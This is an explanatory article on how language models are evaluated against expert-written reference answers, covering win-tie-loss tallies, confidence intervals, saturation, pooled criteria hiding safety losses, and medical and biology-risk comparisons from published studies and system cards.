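# Comparing AI answers with expert reference answers: tallies, ties and release decisions

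## How a comparison with an expert's answer works

Comparison with an expert reference answer is a method of evaluating language models, the AI systems that write text in response to a prompt. A human expert and the model each answer the same prompt, and the expert's answer serves as the reference. Another expert reads both and decides which is better, or calls a tie. Over hundreds of prompts, these verdicts add up to a tally of wins, ties and losses for the model. The method suits questions with no single correct wording, such as requests for medical or legal advice, where a computer cannot check the answer against a key. Developers use the tallies to follow progress from one model to the next and, alongside other tests, to help decide whether a new model is ready for release.

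### One prompt, from question to verdict

Suppose a user asks a harmless question, such as "My nose has been bleeding for five minutes. What should I do?" A doctor writes the reference answer. Drawing on the *Nosebleed* page of Britain's National Health Service, the doctor might tell the user to sit down, lean forward, pinch the nose just above the nostrils for 10 to 15 minutes and breathe through the mouth. The doctor adds that the user should go to an emergency department if the bleeding lasts longer than that or started after a blow to the head. The model's answer to the same question is longer. It gives the same steps and adds a tip to avoid hot drinks and nose-blowing for the next 24 hours, but it mentions the emergency department only for bleeding that does not stop.

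A second doctor now sees the question and the two answers, unlabelled and in random order, and gives a verdict on each criterion, meaning each quality the evaluators want to judge separately. The doctor finds no inaccuracies in either answer and records a tie on accuracy. The model wins on completeness because its answer includes advice for the next day, but loses on avoidance of harm because a reader who has hit their head might stay at home. Each verdict is added to the total for its own criterion.

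Published studies follow this pattern. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), Singhal, Tu and colleagues collected physicians' answers to 1,066 medical questions of the kind that members of the public ask. Physicians then compared these with answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model at the time, on nine criteria, with a tie allowed on each. No physician rated their own answers. The raters favoured the model on eight criteria and the physicians on the other, which was whether an answer contained inaccurate or irrelevant content. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) used the same design to study diabetes counselling, and also gave raters each patient's case materials so that they could judge whether the advice fitted the patient.

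The random order and missing labels are meant to rule out other explanations for a win, since some raters lean towards whichever answer they read first and some have firm opinions about AI. But raters can still guess who wrote an unlabelled answer. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by an AI system and one by a medical expert, and named the source correctly in only 26 percent of 62 trials. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. The physicians apparently noticed differences between the texts but misinterpreted them; one thought the human's text had "AI speech patterns". A wrong guess about the source can bias a verdict as easily as a right one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) also warned in *GDPval*, a test built on workplace tasks, that habits of style may make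 some models recognisable.

### Why compare instead of giving marks

Experts could instead mark each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. In principle, marks give more information than a comparison, because the difference between two marks shows which answer is better and by how much.

Experts don't give marks consistently. One may give a 3 where another gives a 4, and the same expert may grow stricter as the day goes on. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested how much this matters. For each of seven tasks, such as estimating distances between cities or counting spelling mistakes, they randomly assigned 100 online workers either to put a number on every item or to pick the larger of two. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which item had received the higher one. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all seven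 tasks, and workers finished sooner. The benefit varied a lot. Direct comparison reduced the error rate from 46 percent to 17 percent for city distances, but only from 46 percent to 40 percent for spelling mistakes.

Those were laypeople doing short tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, using AI-written answers deliberately produced at three levels of quality. When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9 percent of the time. When they scored answers against a detailed checklist, the answer intended to be better got the higher score 54.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist took 4.7.

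The better answers were also longer, however. When the researchers reversed the lengths in a follow-up, they estimated that about 66 percent of the comparing lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Thorough legal answers need more space, so favouring longer ones may partly reflect sound judgement, but the lawyers may equally have used length as a shortcut, which would also help to explain their speed.

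The medical evidence has a similar weakness. When Singhal and colleagues had physicians mark answers one at a time, the marks did not clearly separate Med-PaLM 2's answers from the physicians', but the comparisons did. The comparisons covered 1,066 questions and the marking covered 140, so the larger sample may explain much of the difference. The model's answers to those 140 questions were also longer, with a median of 794 characters against about 338 for the physicians'.

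Comparison also has drawbacks. A verdict of "better" doesn't show how much better an answer is. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found in computational experiments that overall scores ranked models more reliably than comparisons did, and that comparisons needed more data to produce stable rankings when ties were frequent. For a release decision, the more serious problem is that a comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is in absolute terms, so one answer to the nosebleed question could win even if both were dangerous.

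### Two senses of "safety-relevant"

Developers describe many of these comparisons as safety-relevant, but whether a win over the expert is good for safety depends on the questions. In health advice, a good answer protects the person who asked, so a win is good news and a loss may mean that someone gets hurt. When the questions are about something like how to produce a dangerous pathogen, a good answer would help someone do harm. A win is then a warning, and so is a tie, because it suggests that the model can stand in for a specialist.

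AI laboratories test for dangerous knowledge much as they test for helpful advice. OpenAI (2024) had biology experts compare its o1 model's answers with experts' answers to questions about biological threats. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares the model's scores on difficult biology questions with those of scientists with doctorates. Anthropic has reported that its Claude models outscored experts on several biology tests. It treats this as a matter of risk, but cautions that quiz scores do not establish how much a model would help in practice.

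The two kinds of evaluation also differ in which mistake does damage: overrating the model on health advice, or underrating it on dangerous knowledge. Pooling both kinds of prompt in one tally makes no sense, because a rise in the win rate could then mean better first aid, better instructions for a weapon, or both.

### An invented tally of 400 prompts

Suppose a developer tests the model it has in use, the current model, on 400 health questions, with accuracy as the only criterion. One expert gives one verdict on each pair of answers. These numbers are invented and serve as the example throughout.

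| Current model against the reference answers (invented) | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| Share of 400 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Scoring each win as +1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1 gives an average of 0.10, which means wins lead losses by 10 percentage points. Explaining how far the developer can rely on that figure requires four statistical terms.

A different set of 400 questions would have given a somewhat different lead. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value 95 times in 100 if repeated many times with fresh samples. In the example, the scores of +1, 0 and −1 have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.70. Dividing this by the square root of 400 gives 0.035, and going 1.96 times that distance either side of 0.10 gives an interval from about 3 to 17 points. The 95 percent describes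 how often the method works over many samples, though people often misread it as the chance that the true lead lies between 3 and 17. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. The interval also accounts only for chance differences between samples. If the questions are unrepresentative or the raters favor long answers, the true lead can be well outside it.

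Statistical significance concerns whether luck alone could easily have produced the result. Of the 400 comparisons, 200 were decisive, meaning they ended in a win or a loss. If each of these were equally likely to be a win or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80 would occur about 6 times in 1,000. This probability, 0.006, is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, but a significant difference can still be too small to matter.

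The opposite error, reading "not significant" as "equal", is more dangerous for a release. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare answers from four AI systems with one another. On accuracy, the clinical tool OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 points, with an interval from 18.4 to 30.8, which is clearly more than luck (though OpenEvidence ran the survey). Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, scored −1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.70 and an interval from −9.3 to 6.3, so the data fit a clear deficit about as well as a modest lead.

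Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. If the true lead were 10 points and half of all comparisons ended in ties, a tally of 400 prompts would reach significance about four times in five. A tally of 100 prompts would do so only about three times in ten. Singhal and colleagues described their 140-question marking exercise as largely underpowered.

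The developer has to choose the margin, which is the largest decline it would accept, because it can't be calculated from the verdicts. The developer needs to set one in advance because no finite number of comparisons can prove that a new model is not even slightly worse than the old one. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug trials uses the same idea. It requires the whole confidence interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin and gives no universal rule for the margin's size. Suppose the margin is 5 points and a new model's lead appears to be 1 point lower than the old one's. If the interval runs from 4 points worse to 2 points better, the new model passes, a result statisticians call non-inferiority. With the same estimate but an interval from 8 points worse to 6 points better, it would fail because the decline could be larger than 5 points.

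### Three questions behind one tally

People tend to use a single tally like the invented one to judge whether the model is as good as an expert, whether it is better than the last model, and whether it is safe enough.

The 400 verdicts directly compare the current model's answers only with those of experts. These raters found the model's answers more accurate on balance than the reference answers, with 120 wins and 80 losses. This result covers only these written answers to these questions. A doctor who could examine the patient, or ask what medicines they take, might do better than the doctor who wrote the reference answer.

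To find out whether a new model improves on the last one, evaluators need a second set of verdicts, either on the new model against the same reference answers or on the two models side by side. Singhal and colleagues compared Med-PaLM 2 side by side with its predecessor, Med-PaLM, rather than infer the improvement from the results against physicians. The new model did better on eight of the nine criteria. On the ninth, inaccurate or irrelevant content, raters marked down the new model in 18.4 percent of cases and the old one in 21.5 percent, but the difference was not significant.

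Safety needs a different measure, the failure rate, which is the share of answers that experts judge unacceptable when they assess each one on its own. The invented tally doesn't include this rate, so its 200 ties could be 200 pairs of sound answers, or they could include dozens of pairs in which doctor and model made the same mistake. To assess safety, Singhal and colleagues had physicians rate answers individually on 240 questions designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. The physicians rated 90.6 percent of Med-PaLM 2's answers as carrying a low risk of harm, up from 79.4 percent for Med-PaLM, but nearly one answer in ten still lacked a low-risk rating. More wins would not necessarily reduce that share. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) found substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers even among models that clinicians often preferred.

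## How the expert's answer is written and what it can measure

Whether a model wins depends as much on the reference answer as on the model's answer. The doctor in the nosebleed example could have written the advice in two minutes between patients, or spent an hour on it with the guidelines open. The same model answer would be much less likely to beat the second version. A claim that a model "outperformed doctors" means little until the evaluators explain which doctors wrote the answers and under what conditions.

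### The choices behind a reference answer

Evaluators first choose who will write the expert answer. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), a test of AI models on women's health, recruited gynaecologists, fertility nurses and a specialist in gynaecological cancer, but also orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training. All are experts, but a model would presumably beat an orthopaedic surgeon more easily than a gynaecologist on a question about the menopause.

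Evaluators also decide how long the expert may take and whether to allow web searches. A tight limit produces an answer like the advice a patient might get from a busy clinic, and unlimited time produces one closer to the expert's best. Either can be a sensible standard, but beating the time-limited answer proves less. If the expert may use AI as well, the reference shows what an expert can do with an assistant. When that assistant is the model under test, or a closely related one, both answers may contain the same mistake and the rater may record a tie.

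The expert and the model also need the same information. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 test conversations discussed below, includes 115 in which the user sends a follow-up message. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, found that the standard testing software sent the model only the last message, which might be a request for a table with no hint of the subject. Sending the whole conversation raised their AI system's score by about 6 points.

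Some evaluators collect several expert answers and keep the best, and OpenAI selected among expert answers for its biology comparisons. Selection makes the reference answer much harder to beat. Suppose a model and four doctors, all equally able, answer a question and a rater ranks the five answers without ties. The model would beat the best of the doctors' answers only 20 percent of the time, because each of the five answers is equally likely to come first.

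Experts and models also write in different styles. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors do not typically write chat-style replies to medical questions, according to The Decoder's news report *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When doctors do write them, they are brief. The experts who wrote for Maurya and colleagues averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. Evaluators can ask the model for shorter answers, or have an editor add headings and fuller sentences to the expert's text. But an editor who adds a missing warning becomes a second author, and the comparison no longer tests the model against the first author's knowledge.

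### Physicians and models on HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI models on 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI assembled with 262 doctors. Each conversation has a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should include and the mistakes it should avoid. An AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers against these rubrics.

Physicians who wrote answers on their own scored lowest. Others started from answers by September 2024 models and improved them. When physicians started from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, they could no longer raise the scores. Those models are long out of date, but the result suggests that giving an expert an AI draft may not strengthen a reference. The marking may explain part of this, because the rubric rewards each extra point and a physician therefore gains little by cutting a rambling answer to its essentials.

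In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers questions that clinicians ask in their own work. This time the physicians answered cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. They scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the chatbot with a medical search tool. About a third of the cases came from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in AI models, which should have favoured the physicians if anything. But OpenAI designed the test and built the winning model.

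More recent scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update of ChatGPT, and from a September comparison by the software company Vellum.

| Who or what wrote the answers | Score on HealthBench Professional | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | The Decoder, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder, April 2026 |
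| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.0 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | Vellum, September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | Vellum, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | Vellum, September 2026 |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol probably differ because OpenAI released two versions of the model, in July and August, and can run each at different levels of effort. The strongest models are now about 20 points ahead of the physicians. GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick model that Sol replaced in ChatGPT, was still behind the physicians.

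These numbers are average scores, not win rates. For each case, an AI grader adds up the points an answer earns, deducts penalties and divides by the maximum available. The results are then averaged over all 525 cases and adjusted for length. A model can therefore have a higher average than physicians and still lose most direct comparisons. Suppose the physicians score 50 on each of ten cases, while the model scores 45 on seven of them and 90 on the other three. The model's average is 58.5, even though it scored lower than the physicians on seven of the ten cases.

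OpenAI adjusts for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so in August Sol's average of 2,894 characters lowered its score by about 2.6 points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, whose employer develops a rival system, object that such a penalty may discourage useful warnings. They also found that the effect of length depends on the grader. When they cut their system's average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, its score rose by 1.1 points with GPT-5.4 as the grader and fell by 1.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

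OpenAI published no confidence intervals for the April scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate the typical chance error in their own system's score at about 2.3 points. If the other scores are similarly uncertain, the 15-point gap between the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians is far too large to be chance, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.1-point lead over the physicians could easily be chance.

### A weak reference and a stronger one

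Inexperienced doctors working quickly can produce a reference too weak to support any conclusion about safety. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 short case descriptions written by nurses. The clinicians were 51 medical graduates, 27 of whom had less than a year of experience. They wrote their answers by hand, usually in 10 to 15 minutes per case. Their median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 with the source hidden.

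| Criterion (5 is the best rating) | Clinicians | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |

If a developer used these clinicians' answers as references and a new model tied with them on avoidance of harm, the developer could truthfully report that the model was on a par with doctors. But the model's advice might deserve only about 3.2 out of 5 for the severity of the harm it could cause. Even the lowest-rated of the five models could drop more than a full point on that scale before it tied with the clinicians.

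The ratings don't prove that these doctors would treat patients badly. The doctors were advising a nurse and could assume that the nurse knew the basics, whereas the researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Mwaniki and colleagues say that the two tasks were not equivalent, and that some low-scoring answers may reflect sensible decisions for a clinic with few resources. Still, raters can only judge what the doctors wrote. The researchers had already removed 231 incomplete or low-quality answers from the larger pool before drawing their sample, and the remaining answers still scored poorly on omissions.

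Physicians did better in an American study of handoff notes, which emergency doctors write to brief the ward receiving a patient. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three senior physicians rate two notes for each of 50 patients, one from routine hospital work and one generated by an AI system. The physicians' notes averaged 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety, and the AI's 4.06. Reviewers gave the AI's omissions the second-worst mark for safety in 13 of 150 ratings, but never marked the physicians' omissions that low.

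These doctors wrote about patients in their own department, in a format they used at work, and they often included knowledge missing from the records the AI received. The AI was also weak by today's standards, because the hospital required patient data to stay on site and its hardware limited the researchers to a small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. A current model might well do better.

The two studies used different raters and scales, so the 4.50 and the 3.16 are not directly comparable. But within each study, the marks for the human answers indicate how good an answer that ties with them would be. Developers who rely on wins and ties can get the same information by asking experts to rate a sample of the reference answers separately from the AI answers.

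### When the model nearly always wins

As models improve, they beat the same reference answers more often, until wins approach 100 percent and the tally no longer separates a good model from a better one, a problem called saturation. In 2025 the best model in the workplace test by Patwardhan and colleagues matched or beat the human expert's work in 47.6 percent of cases, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher.

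The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. Suppose a candidate model would beat the current model in 60 percent of direct comparisons, with no ties. Its odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Under the formula, its odds against any reference are 1.5 times the current model's odds against that reference. The table applies this to references of different strength.

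| Current model's wins over the reference | Candidate's wins over the reference | Extra wins in 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40 |
| 80% | 85.7% | 23 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 1 |

The improvement is the same in every row. It produces 40 extra wins against the hardest reference, which is clearly more than chance, but six or fewer against an easy one, which could easily be chance.

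The same effect can hide a decline in quality. Suppose the current model beats the expert's answer on 96.6 percent of prompts and the candidate does so on 95 percent. With 400 prompts for each model, the confidence interval would include a decline of up to about 4.4 points. The candidate would therefore pass the test with the 5-point margin from the earlier example, even though it would lose to the current model in 60 percent of direct comparisons.

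Mwaniki and colleagues had a similar problem. They could not reliably rank their five models, because all five did so well that their estimated scores overlapped on most criteria. Rubric scores can also bunch near the maximum. Four OpenAI models scored between 94.6 and 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, which contains only the most thoroughly validated criteria. The same four ranged from 32.9 to 54.0 on HealthBench Professional.

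### Finding a reference that still works

Evaluators can try to strengthen the reference by using better-matched specialists, giving them more time or choosing the best of several answers. HealthBench Professional suggests that the first two may not be enough, since its physicians had both and still finished well behind. If evaluators replace the references, they also have to test the current model against the new ones. Otherwise a candidate could look like a regression only because it was compared with stronger references.

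Several references per prompt give a finer measure than one. Maurya and colleagues collected four to six answers to each of their 47 questions from experts who could not see one another's work. They showed all of these to an AI judge, which marked each model's answer against a rubric. The experts' answers could also be compared directly with a model's. A model might beat two of five experts on one question and all five on another, and a single careless expert would affect the result less. The extra references stop helping if the model beats all of them.

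Evaluators can also drop the fixed reference and compare models with each other. *WorkFactory* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA, a variant of Patwardhan and colleagues' test in which an AI judge compares two submissions. Elo ratings, a system from chess, then estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses against the others. These ratings have no ceiling, but a high rating only means that a model beats other models.

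Evaluators can find out what parity with experts looks like by comparing experts with each other. In the invented example, the developer could ask a second group of doctors to answer the same 400 questions under the same conditions as the first group. Raters would then compare the two sets of human answers the same way they compared the model's answers with the references.

| Compared with the reference answers (invented) | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
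|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group of doctors | 100 | 200 | 100 | 75% |
| Current model | 120 | 200 | 80 | 80% |

The model's 80 percent is only five points above the 75 percent that ordinary doctors would reach against their equals. When wins and losses are equal, the wins-or-ties rate is 50 percent plus half the share of ties. The 47.6 percent that Patwardhan and colleagues reported was therefore below parity, however many ties it included.

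Real groups of doctors may not split so evenly. If the second group lost more often than it won, the original authors were probably stronger than their peers, and a model could lose to them more often than it beat them while still matching a typical doctor. The developer would also need to check each criterion separately, because doctors might tie far more often on accuracy than on completeness.

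## Judging each criterion separately

Evaluators influence the result through the questions they ask, how they show the answers and which verdicts they allow. For example, a doctor asked which nosebleed answer is better might well pick the model's because it is fuller. Asking which answer is more likely to lead to an injury gives the same doctor a reason to notice that the model mentioned the emergency department only for bleeding that does not stop.

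### Instructions, order and wording

Evaluators often don't publish the instructions they give human raters. An AI judge needs written instructions, which are easier to examine. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of training models to be safe and helpful. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, to compare smaller models' answers with reference answers and mark each answer better, worse or a draw on each of seven criteria: harmlessness, factuality, correct language, conciseness, proactivity (whether a refusal explains the dangers and suggests an alternative), wrongly refusing a harmless question and wrongly answering a harmful one.

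For two of the three sets of harmful questions, the judge model wrote the references and people then corrected them, so the judge may have favoured its own style.

The published prompt always puts the reference before the answer being tested. Janiak and colleagues argue that counting draws as successes reduces the effect of order, but a fixed order can still bias the result. Suppose a model deserves to win 75 percent of comparisons, with no ties, but in one pair out of ten the rater picks whichever answer comes first. The model then wins 67.5 percent if the reference always comes first, 77.5 percent if its own answer does, and 72.5 percent if the order is random. Random order slightly understates the model's lead, but it would do the same to an expert's lead. Evaluators can also show some pairs in both orders and count how often the verdict changes.

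The prompt included four worked examples, all with a draw on safety, which may have encouraged the judge to call draws. One example, which compares two refusals to help with shoplifting, also seems to have its verdicts reversed. The longer refusal mentions criminal penalties and offers advice on protecting a shop, yet the researchers marked it worse on proactivity and better on conciseness. A mistake like that on a training sheet for human raters could mislead all of them in the same direction.

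The definition of each criterion matters as much as the examples. This study's definition of harmlessness covers everything from animal cruelty to invasion of privacy, and also counts speech on controversial political topics as a fault. A broad definition catches more problems, but two raters who disagree may have different parts of it in mind. For health advice, evaluators could ask a narrower question, such as which answer is more likely to cause injury if the user follows it exactly. That wording also discourages raters from rewarding an answer just because it contains more warnings.

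Evaluators then choose which verdicts to offer. When OpenAI compared the safety of its o1 model with that of the older GPT-4o in 2024, specialist testers talked to both at once without knowing which was which. They could mark either model as "less safe", mark both as equally safe or choose "unknown". They rated o1 safer in 59.75 percent of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28.48 percent, with ties in 11.76 percent. These figures add up to 100 percent after rounding, so OpenAI must have either dropped the "unknown" verdicts or counted them as ties. It also counted only conversations in which a tester saw at least one unsafe answer, so "equally safe" will often have meant that both models were about equally unsafe.

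Some evaluators also ask for an overall verdict. A rater who gives it first may then mark the criteria to fit, perhaps without noticing. Asking about the criteria first makes the rater look for specific faults, but it can also change the overall verdict, because someone who has just been thinking about harm will probably give it more weight. For a safety decision, that is a smaller problem than criteria marked to fit a verdict. In either order, evaluators still need a separate judgment on harm, since Elhassan and colleagues found harmful answers even from models that clinicians often preferred.

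### Why verdicts on different criteria rise together

A fluent, well-organised answer tends to score higher on every criterion. Readers find it clearer, which is fair, but they may also assume that a writer who explains things well has the facts right. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It can also work in reverse, when an awkward sentence makes sound advice seem doubtful.

Something similar may have happened in OpenAI's safety comparison. In some of the conversations that o1 lost to GPT-4o, OpenAI found that o1's refusals were shorter and left out explanations or places to find help. The testers sometimes preferred the fuller refusal. Pointing a person in distress to a helpline can make a response safer, but testers may also have rated some refusals as less safe just because they were curt.

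Criteria can also overlap by definition. Janiak and colleagues judged harmlessness separately from wrongly answering a harmful question, but the two error rates never differed by more than about two percentage points for any training method or set of questions, so the second criterion added almost nothing. Criteria with distinct definitions can still be related, because an answer with a serious factual error may well be dangerous too.

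A win on five related criteria is weaker evidence than a win on five unrelated ones. The correlation between two sets of verdicts is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. If every pair among *k* criteria has the same correlation *r*, and the verdicts on each vary equally, then the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times the variance of a single criterion. With five criteria and a correlation of 0.6, this is 0.68, about the same as for an average of one and a half unrelated criteria. A developer who collects five verdicts on each of 400 prompts therefore has 2,000 verdicts, but only as much information as about 590 independent ones would provide. A confidence interval that treated all 2,000 as independent would be little more than half as wide as it should be.

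Evaluators can test raters for a halo effect by including pairs of answers with a known difference. They might delete one essential warning from a sound answer and leave the style alone. Careful raters should mark the altered answer down on completeness and avoidance of harm but not on clarity. In a second pair, the evaluators could make the wording clumsy and keep the advice the same. If the verdicts on accuracy also fall, the raters are probably responding to style.

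### How a pooled tally hides a loss on safety

Criteria can be correlated and still measure different things. A new model can write more clearly but give more dangerous advice, and adding all the verdicts together can hide both changes. Suppose the developer in the invented example now asks raters to judge clarity and avoidance of harm as well as accuracy, and tests a candidate model on the same 400 prompts.

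| Wins / ties / losses against the reference answers (invented) | Current model | Candidate model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 120 / 200 / 80 | 120 / 200 / 80 |
| Clarity | 140 / 160 / 100 | 170 / 160 / 70 |
| Avoidance of harm | 60 / 300 / 40 | 30 / 300 / 70 |
| All verdicts pooled | 320 / 660 / 220 | 320 / 660 / 220 |

The current model and the candidate have identical pooled tallies. On avoidance of harm, however, the current model leads the experts by 5 percentage points, while the candidate trails them by 10. That 15-point decline is three times the 5-point margin from the earlier example and too large to attribute to chance. A 15-point gain on clarity offsets it in the candidate's pooled tally.

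Pooling the criteria allows a gain in clarity to offset an increase in harm. The developer could give harm more weight, and doubling its weight would reveal the decline here. But under any fixed weight, a large enough gain in clarity could still offset some extra harm. The developer can prevent this by requiring the candidate to pass on every criterion. Asking raters for an overall verdict doesn't prevent it, because each rater weighs the criteria privately and the developer never learns the weights.

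The same problem can arise inside a single criterion. Janiak and colleagues combined harmlessness, wrong refusals and wrong answers to harmful questions into one safety score. On one set of harmful questions, their baseline model wrongly gave harmful answers 91 percent of the time, yet its safety score was 38.6 percent. That score matches a simple average of the three measures, which was pulled up because the model almost never refused a harmless question.

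Their results also include a case where one criterion improved while another got worse, which only separate figures can show. One of the training methods, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On another group of test questions, it raised the safety score from 60.3 to 90.5 percent but lowered the conciseness score from 53.4 to 31.7 percent.

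Janiak and colleagues counted draws as successes and did not report them separately, so the study can't show how often the models merely equalled the references on safety. Human annotators checked 1,920 pairs across the criteria and agreed with the AI judge on 98.4 percent of safety verdicts. That is reassuring, but two refusals are easy to call a draw, and if many of the pairs were like this, high agreement would be easy to reach.

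### Biology experts compare o1 with other experts

The December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI's public report on the model's safety tests, describes how 46 biology experts compared models' answers with other experts' answers to long-form questions about biological threats. On these questions, a model's win is a sign of possible danger. For each pair, the experts judged separately which answer addressed the question more accurately, which was easier to understand and which gave a procedure that would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. They made thousands of comparisons across seven versions of OpenAI's models.

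The reference answers came from an earlier test of GPT-4o, in which experts had internet access. For each comparison, OpenAI picked one of the three highest-scoring expert answers at random and formatted it to reduce differences in style. The version of o1 without safety training won 75 percent of comparisons on accuracy, 69 percent on understanding and 80 percent on ease of execution.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* from September 2024 covers an earlier round, in which 44 experts made 5,575 comparisons. The table combines the two rounds. All four models are versions without the final safety measures. The last column is a simple average that OpenAI did not publish.

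| Wins over the expert's answer | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 55.6% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% | 74.7% |

The average score rises by about 10 points from GPT-4o to o1-mini, while the score for understanding falls by almost 11. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that o1-mini was better on every criterion. The raters evidently distinguished between the criteria, though some halo effect may have remained.

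Ease of execution is the hardest of the three criteria to interpret. o1-mini beat the experts on ease more often than o1-preview did, but less often on accuracy. The raters were comparing written procedures, and a procedure can look easy because its author left something out. A high win rate on ease is therefore more worrying when the win rate on accuracy is also high, as it was for o1.

OpenAI's text gives no tie rate for either round, so the results near 50 percent are ambiguous. GPT-4o's 51.5 percent on accuracy means near-parity with the selected experts if raters had to choose a winner, but GPT-4o may have been well ahead if they could call a tie, because the other 48.5 percent would then include ties as well as losses. The text also omits confidence intervals and rater agreement. If the September comparisons were split evenly, each of the five model versions would have about 1,115,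 giving a confidence interval of roughly 3 points either side. Repeated use of the same raters and questions would probably make the true uncertainty larger. Even so, GPT-4o's 61.2 percent on understanding looks like a clear lead, though OpenAI described the model only as "competitive" with the experts on all three criteria.

OpenAI left out the aggregate win rates of the safeguarded versions because those models consistently refused to answer at some stages of the test. Refusals are hard to judge against an expert's answer, and they let the rater identify which answer came from the model, so the comparison is no longer blind. Suppose a model wins 75 percent of the comparisons in which it answers but refuses 40 percent of the questions. If evaluators count refusals as losses, its win rate falls to 45 percent and it looks weaker than the experts, even though its underlying ability hasn't changed.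 If they exclude refusals, its win rate is 75 percent, but only for the questions it answered. OpenAI's published rates describe what the model could do without safeguards, so they don't show what the public would get from it.

OpenAI repeated the comparison in January 2025. According to its *o3 mini system card*, o3-mini without safeguards did better than both o1 and the experts on all three criteria. The later card for OpenAI's deep research tool and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not list the comparison among their biology tests. Current tests still compare models with experts, but they use scores on set questions instead of asking raters to choose between two answers.

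The Astra card also shows how much the treatment of refusals can change a score. Astra scored 63.3 percent on one set of 60 multiple-choice questions, but 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals and partial answers given for safety reasons as correct. The expert benchmark was 80 percent, so the scoring rule determined whether Astra exceeded it. For dangerous knowledge, the higher score is the cautious one because it reflects the assumption that the model could have answered every question it refused.

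### Physicians compare GPT-5.5 Instant with other physicians

OpenAI's June 2026 post *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* compares physicians with several generations of models at replying to representative health conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and internet access but no help from AI. A separate panel of physicians compared their replies with the models' on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, above both the physicians and the older models on every criterion.

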